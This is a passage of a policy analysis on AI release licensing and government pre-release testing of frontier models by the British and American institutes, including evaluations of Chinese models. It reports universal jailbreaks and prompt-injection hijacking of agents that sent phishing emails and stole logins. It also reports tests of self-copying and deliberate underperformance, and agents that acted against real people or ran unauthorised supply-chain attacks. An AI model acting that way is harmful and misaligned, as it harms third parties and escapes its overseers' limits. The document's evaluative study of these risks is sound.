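Large firms might end up controlling who can release models. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for such firms, raised this risk themselves. A regulator that knows less than the companies may come to rely on them, and an expensive licence protects the firms that already have one. The researchers suggested subsidies for smaller developers, independent advice, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and a waiting period before former officials could work for a regulated company. Bengio and colleagues would also exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. These measures would help new entrants with their costs but do less to reduce the regulator's dependence on a few companies for knowledge of frontier models. That dependence is a good argument for governments to have their own testers.

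Requiring tests before release also causes delay, which has drawbacks. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that premature rules could become entrenched while people still barely understood the technology, and could even slow safety research. The London signatories answered that a delay need not be permanent and gives people time to fix the weaknesses a model can exploit. They wanted trusted defenders to get the model early, so that hospitals and power companies could repair their systems before attackers had access. This works well for cyberattacks, where a patch can remove the danger, but less well for biological threats, because vaccines and air filters take much longer to deploy than software updates. Authors who want to spread AI widely object to licensing itself, regardless of the delay.

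The lack of an agreed pass mark is a more serious problem. Bengio and colleagues replied that regulators should allow large safety margins while tests are poor and reduce them as the tests improve. Putting the burden of proof on the developer also means that missing evidence counts against release. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and any small test has statistical limits. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers how specific the requirements on developers should be. A precise rule, such as a maximum score on a named hacking test, is easy to enforce but goes out of date quickly. A broad duty to keep risk acceptable lasts longer but leaves the hard judgement to the regulator. In July 2026 the Singapore contributors still listed practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among their research priorities. A regulator could make release depend on tests before that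 research is finished, but for now its pass mark would be a political choice informed by science.

A government test before release can also come too late, because the company's own staff may already have used the model for months, and thieves may have stolen it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed development licences partly for this reason, and noted that the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who hold the most dangerous germs and toxins. The problem has grown since then, because developers now use AI systems to automate much of their own safety and oversight work. The first IDAIS statement covered training as well as deployment, but the London plan to delay release would not, by itself, stop a company from using the model internally.

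### The nearest laws in force

According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some risk-management practices are becoming legal requirements in a few places. The United States does not yet require government tests. Its June 2026 executive order set up voluntary access before release and rejected mandatory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

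The European Union's AI Act lets a public authority test models itself, but companies do not need its approval before releasing a model. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models and reduce the risks. The Commission's AI Office may run its own evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when a company's documents leave doubts. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts. The Commission can then restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act set 2 August 2026 for these enforcement powers to begin.

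In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Brian Tse, who runs the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, described China's rules as requiring registration and licensing of all generative models before deployment. However, the interim measures in force since August 2023 apply only to services for the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These checks deal largely with what a chatbot may tell people, including politically forbidden content, and much less with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI cover that kind of danger in a separate framework, which includes tests for extreme risks before release. They published its second version in July 2026, but it is not a law, so a developer can ignore it and still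 release its model.

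## What government testers found when companies gave early access, 2024 to 2026

While scientists were designing rules to tie a model's release to test results, the British and American institutes were testing the models that companies agreed to share. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. That summer, US AISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, who co-wrote the 2021 monitoring proposal, called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

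### The joint tests of 2024

In November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and Anthropic saw the findings before it released the model. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards.

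In most of the practical tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to complete a task step by step. US AISI used 40 hacking challenges from public competitions. It gave o1 ten attempts at each, ended an attempt after 100 messages, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately. Experts rated their difficulty, and an "apprentice" task, for example, required the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience. Both institutes also ran older models for comparison.

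| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

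In the machine-learning test, 0% means the AI system made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human improvement. The other figures are success rates.

Many of these differences are tiny. The Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so the gap between 36% and 29% is a single task. A month later, when the suite had 13 tasks at that level, the same upgraded Sonnet scored 46%. The o1 figure is uncertain because the technical report on that model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's overview also uses 36%. The clearest advance was o1's 45% on the American challenges, where it solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, but the error bars overlap with those of the next best model.

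US AISI tested the models' biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which PhD-level experts had also answered. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than the experts on three of the five question sets, about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when given specialist software. o1 performed much like the other models. UK AISI also ran biology tests but did not publish the findings.

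The safeguard results were the most worrying. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks (inputs designed to get round a model's refusals), and most worked on Sonnet. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and also routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness.

Both institutes said they had access to the models for "a limited period" but did not disclose how many days. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that users would probably find ways to get better performance from the model than the testers had. The tests also cost far less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so a determined attacker could afford many more attempts. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to write workarounds. These problems may help explain its poor software engineering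 score.

Both technical reports also state that the results do not show whether a model is safe or fit for release. NIST published the Sonnet findings four weeks after the model came out and the o1 findings 13 days after that model came out.

### Britain's review of two years of testing

By late 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models but had shared the results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies". It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that December. The report combines results from many models and avoids ranking developers, so it is a better guide to the pace of progress than to any one product.

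UK AISI measures models' hacking ability partly by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can finish. In early 2023 models had an even chance of completing tasks of less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they could manage tasks of over an hour, with the length doubling roughly every eight months. Their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50%. In 2025 UK AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, the kind that normally requires more than ten years' experience. Models were still poor at long, multi-stage attacks, and in a simulated network with nine hidden flags they rarely found the second or third.

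Elicitation affected these figures. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools around one leading model, which raised its success rate on practice tasks by nearly ten percentage points. With the better setup, the model could reach a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed before.

Models improved faster in biology and chemistry than the 2024 tests might have suggested. UK AISI wrote over 280 open-ended questions for each subject and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models' biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', which works out at roughly 61%. The models were also almost 90% better than experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. In mid-2025 they overtook experts at doing this from photographs, of a petri dish for example, which a beginner may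 find easier to provide than a technical description.

UK AISI also ran a human uplift study, which is closer to the real worry. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used frontier models than for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with a model would have been about 54%.

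UK AISI had some of the protocols written by models carried out in a laboratory, and they worked. It also found that beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Beginners who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though diligence may explain both their heavier use and their success. UK AISI had not yet published most of its data on this. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They could find the right sequences in a database but failed to put them together in the right order.

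UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, meaning a technique that bypasses safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But the best-protected systems had become much harder to break. The institute compared two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert ten minutes to break with a publicly known trick, while the second took more than seven hours and a new method.

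That improvement did not extend to all models or all topics. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards on topics other than biology were often weaker. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, a government tester who keeps finding weaknesses could noticeably improve a company's safeguards, provided the company wants to fix them.

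The review also covered abilities that a model would need to escape human control. Models' success rates on simplified tasks related to copying themselves onto other computers rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. Models could also deliberately do badly on a test when told to. UK AISI had not seen a model try either spontaneously.

### Mythos and the hacking tests of 2026

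Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

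UK AISI's tests provided evidence from an organisation with no product to sell. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks, but AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The model had also completed The Last Ones, but it failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way. In May, AISI reported that a newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

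The sceptics were right that Mythos did not stay far ahead of other models for long. GPT-5.5 at first completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In the May figures it completed three of ten, which equalled the first Mythos result. But that is equally a reason to worry about both models. The absence of a catastrophe soon after a launch is weak evidence that the worry is misplaced, since OpenAI had put safeguards on its model and criminals need time to change how they work.

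In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, this time for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The non-profit METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

By this point the tests were becoming too easy. Only six tasks in UK AISI's suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a fairly low token limit. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a task length for them.

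UK AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The simulated network follows many recommended defences and, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved it in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

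Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and one took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models came up with hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

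Attackers may soon have similar abilities in models they can run themselves. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in UK AISI's internal hacking tests. AISI later measured a smaller gap but cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

Some 2026 findings concern what models do without permission. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters off. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

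### Whether the results changed anything

Neither institute has reported that any of these tests stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic and OpenAI received the 2024 findings in advance and released both models, even though testers had routinely got round Sonnet's safeguards. OpenAI rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for hacking, and UK AISI said its results supported that rating. UK AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it publicly, with safeguards on, within about a week. UK AISI published its findings about two weeks after the launch.

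Anthropic was clearly cautious about Mythos Preview, but UK AISI does not claim in its account of the tests that it played any part in Anthropic's decisions. The company may have based those decisions entirely on its own evidence.

There is better evidence that test results changed safeguards. The best-documented case is GPT-5.5. UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so customers had to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

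Evidence for other cases comes mainly from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen its defences. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

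These statements are plausible. A company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, and UK AISI independently found that the time needed to break the best safeguards had risen from minutes to hours. But companies choose what to disclose and are unlikely to announce a finding they decided to ignore, so outsiders cannot tell how often government advice leads to a change.

The results have had a more visible effect on governments. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience. Threat assessment worked as intended here, without requiring any power over OpenAI. UK AISI also changed its own methods after its agents acted against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring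 runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October 2026 it could resume most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Why frontier companies want government testers

A company that lets officials attack an unreleased product gives up some control, but it gains, first of all, expertise that it can't easily hire. For the o1 tests, specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped US AISI evaluate hacking, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. People in such agencies may know from classified work which steps in an attack are hard, and so which kinds of help from a model would matter, while a company without access to that work has to guess.

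Companies would also rather deal with one federal tester than with many state regulators. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned US AISI. Participating companies would get a single point of contact with the government's security experts and relief from state laws on AI. OpenAI has since called for more funding for the US centre.

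Anthropic's submission that month emphasized national security. The company wanted the government to keep US AISI, build on the institute's agreements with companies, and develop the staff and secure facilities to test both American and foreign models. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a federal body to do the testing, but Anthropic more clearly wanted to preserve the existing institute. Neither company asked for a release gate in its submission. OpenAI's position had changed considerably since 2023, when Sam Altman proposed one to the Senate.

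A third benefit is credibility, because people may suspect a company of marketing when it says that its model is dangerously good at hacking or that its safeguards are strong. UK AISI's results made Anthropic's claims about Mythos easier to believe. The institute's results can also embarrass a company, as with the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Cautious customers, such as banks and government departments, have more reason to trust a good result from a tester that sometimes publishes bad ones.

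Critics think voluntary access lets companies set the terms. A company can decide which version the testers see, for how long, and with which protections removed. A forum post about the June 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the question of how much access UK AISI had received, and noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A company can also choose how prominently to report the findings. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI mentioned that the two institutes had tested the model but left out their results, so a customer would have had to find them on NIST's website.

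The companies reply that voluntary cooperation lets testers examine a system more than once. Anthropic stresses that both institutes examined successive versions of its defences, which would be harder if each finding could lead to a penalty. OpenAI also argued in 2025 that heavy regulation would slow American companies while Chinese competitors caught up.

Access has clearly improved since 2024, as the companies say. UK AISI tested the 2026 OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the US centre's agreements of May 2026 brought in more developers. But the critics are right that the companies decide on testing and release. UK AISI had no power to insist on another test of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, or to keep the model off the market until it had done one.

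## National-security plans and the testing of rival countries' models, 2024 to 2026

American companies decide how much of an unreleased model government testers may see. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights give up that control, because anyone can download the weights and test them. The US centre has done so repeatedly since September 2025 and has published its findings. Of four prominent American plans for winning an AI race, two call for a government institute to do this work, and the other two include little or no such testing.

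### What the race plans ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI might be doing the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. He expected the government to take charge of AI development through a national project, and he wanted AI companies to tighten security long before then so that China could not steal their results. Developers would stress-test their systems while building them, but his plan has no separate government body that tests models. If the state ran the project, government staff would see every model, but nobody outside the project would check their work.

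*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists. Testing institutes are marginal to this plan because a state that wants to deter a rival has to know how close a secret project is to success, and it can't download a model that the rival is hiding. Spies would have to provide most of the evidence. The plan therefore depends less on an institute than on the government having people who can judge from that evidence how capable the project is.

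The White House gave testing a much larger role in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, working with the developers and other agencies, but did not ask that models pass these evaluations before release. According to CAISI, the plan also directs it to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them.

The strongest case for CAISI is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because companies understand the models best, while the government knows more about weapons and has the duty to protect the country. The report recommends making CAISI the lead federal agency on AI risks, with enough money to do the job.

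Egan and colleagues doubt that voluntary cooperation will last, because openness and safeguards become a greater burden on companies as models improve. They cite Google, which promised in 2024 to report what its systems could do and how outsiders had helped to assess the risks. When it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a brief document and more than a month to publish a fuller evaluation. They want the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. They do not say that a bad result would block a model's release.

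Egan and colleagues also argue that managing risks would help the United States stay ahead. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, even though nobody died at Three Mile Island. They fear that one AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction. Someone who cares only about beating China could accept this argument, as long as the tests don't cause long delays.

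### The new name and mandate of June 2025

In June 2025, before the White House published its plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "re-established" US AISI as CAISI, in NIST's wording. He presented the change as a break with the use of national security to justify censorship and regulation. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British institute's name had in February.

The centre stayed inside NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with companies, and continued testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its role as industry's main contact in government was similar to one President Biden had given US AISI in a national security memorandum in October 2024. Intelligence specialists had already helped with the o1 tests before Lutnick took office.

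The larger change was that CAISI now had to examine other countries' models, which neither Britain nor the United States had asked of its institute in 2023. Lutnick told it to compare American and adversary systems, measure how widely people used foreign ones, and assess the state of international competition. It also had to look for security weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence in adversary systems. He also gave it the more openly commercial task of representing American interests abroad against regulation he considered burdensome.

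In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with American developers to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. One aim of the agreements is now to give the government a clear understanding of international AI competition.

### How a threat assessment works

A government usually starts by testing its own country's models. The United States has the most capable models, so testing them shows what other countries and criminals may have later. Testers look for skills that an attacker would otherwise lack. Egan and colleagues cite a virology test of solving problems in advanced laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did better than 43% of experts, and by 2025 its o3 model did better than 94%. Most virologists in a survey had expected AI to surpass a top team only after 2030.

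Officials with classified knowledge help interpret such scores. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, to assess nuclear risks from its models. CAISI gets similar help from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists it convenes from several agencies.

The next step is to give rival models the same tasks under similar conditions. Testers then have to combine results from many tests, some much harder than others. CAISI does this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

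P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. Testers can also measure the lag in months by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

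A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same overall score as one that is mediocre at both. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains in this calculation, so its three mathematics tests together don't count for more than its one hacking test. A security official would still want to see the hacking result separately.

Testers also check whether someone can hijack a rival's model by hiding instructions in an email or document, and whether the model repeats a government's propaganda. A backdoor is harder to find because the model may behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger, which the testers don't know.

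The last step is to warn people who can act on the results, and a lag in months gives them a rough deadline.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek had attracted worldwide attention that January with its R1 model, and downloads of its models had since risen by nearly 1,000%. CAISI tested R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

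The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. In December CAISI published the scores on eight of the capability tests, along with those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model from Moonshot AI. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
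|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CVE-Bench | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Hacking: Cybench | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| Knowledge in several languages: MMMLU | 82.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| Graduate-level science: GPQA | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
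| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

The "over 20%" is a relative difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved about 84% more tasks than V3.1. On general knowledge, the two scored almost the same.

CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many tokens to finish a task.

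DeepSeek did worse on security than on capability. CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, but in simulated workplaces, agents running on it were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

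There was no standard test for Chinese censorship, so CAISI built its own, Tom's Hardware reported. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In December, CAISI used an expanded set of questions to calculate the share of the party's talking points that each model agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but with only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An American company using the model only in English would therefore see much less censorship than a Chinese-speaking user. The test does not cover other governments' narratives, so it can't show whether American models have a similar bias towards Washington.

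### Later tests of Chinese models

In the December evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than V3.1. It had also attracted few users, with a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face a month after release as R1 had at the same point.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was a larger advance. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On public mathematics tests, V4 was within a few points of GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a reasoning test whose questions few outsiders had seen, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. V4 may have been trained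 on some of the public questions, or the private tests may require skills that it lacks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the Beijing company's model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and comparable at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on AISI's own narrow hacking tasks, so the American estimate of its hacking ability does not depend only on American tests.

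GLM-5.2 was also harder to hijack than its Chinese predecessors. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. The model did worse than closed American models against attacks that an automated system had tailored to it. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop exploits in ten longer tasks, so its safeguards apparently responded more to how a request sounded than to what the work could do.

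In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3 had to turn known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. NIST reports that it scored 32% for partial and complete progress, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

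### Useful comparison or advocacy?

Lutnick announced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, told Axios that he hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a blog post by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, did not reject the findings but aimed to "separate the data from the victory lap". This is sensible, and readers can do it because the scores are published.

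The comparison depends heavily on which American model is used. V3.1 lost to GPT-5 on all eight tests in the table, but beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. Tom's Hardware overstated the results when it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic won every test. The comparison with gpt-oss is important because OpenAI publishes that model's weights, making it the natural American alternative for someone who wants to run and modify a model privately. CAISI was right to use the best American models to measure who leads in AI, but a company choosing between the two open-weight models would have found V3.1 stronger on most of the tasks, though not on hacking.

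CAISI also claimed more about cost than its evidence supported. In a heading, it stated that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the 35% figure came from a comparison with only one American model. CAISI explained its choice of comparison more clearly for V4 in 2026. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI would have had little reason to publish this result if it only wanted to advertise American products.

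CAISI's methods also make its results more credible. It chose its benchmark suite for V4 in advance, so it could not pick tests that the model did badly on. It reproduced some of the scores that the Chinese developers had reported, to check that it was running their models properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised scores by 5 to 10%.

The choice of which reports to publish still favours American companies. NIST's list of the centre's announcements has five entries on tests of Chinese models since September 2025, but its latest entry dedicated to a test of an American model is from 2024, for a joint test with Britain. The reports on Chinese models include American models for comparison, sometimes with unflattering results. CAISI has tested many American models, but readers don't get a similarly detailed account of each one's weaknesses.

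### Open weights and hosted services

Someone who uses DeepSeek or GLM through a company's website may get a different product from someone who downloads the weights. The company can add filters, change the model's instructions, replace the model without notice, and collect what users type. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, and it warns that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI's results therefore show how the model behaves when a business runs it on its own computers, but not what happens to customer data sent to a server in China.

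The comparison of safeguards is less even. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their public versions have, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, since a person running it privately would not have to add them. This is a reasonable way to find out which model a criminal could misuse more easily, but a poor way to tell whether Chinese developers train their models to be less careful than American ones. For that, CAISI would need to include an American open-weight model in the comparison, but its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 used only closed American models.

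For the capability tests, CAISI switched off those extra filters on the American models. The public version of an American model may refuse work that GLM-5.2 will do, so a security engineer who buys access to it may not benefit from the full American lead.

Even the safeguard results for open models are a best case, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

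### From test result to warning

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights became public, and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. The Kimi K3 assessment had appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

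In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Japan's AI safety institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). This supports Anthropic's claim about capability, but not its comparison of safeguards.

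In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese models in American business. The committees cited NIST and an American developer on GLM-5.3, and concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The gap between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was about four months, so the lead had not shrunk dramatically from six. The more important change was that anyone with enough hardware could now use an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

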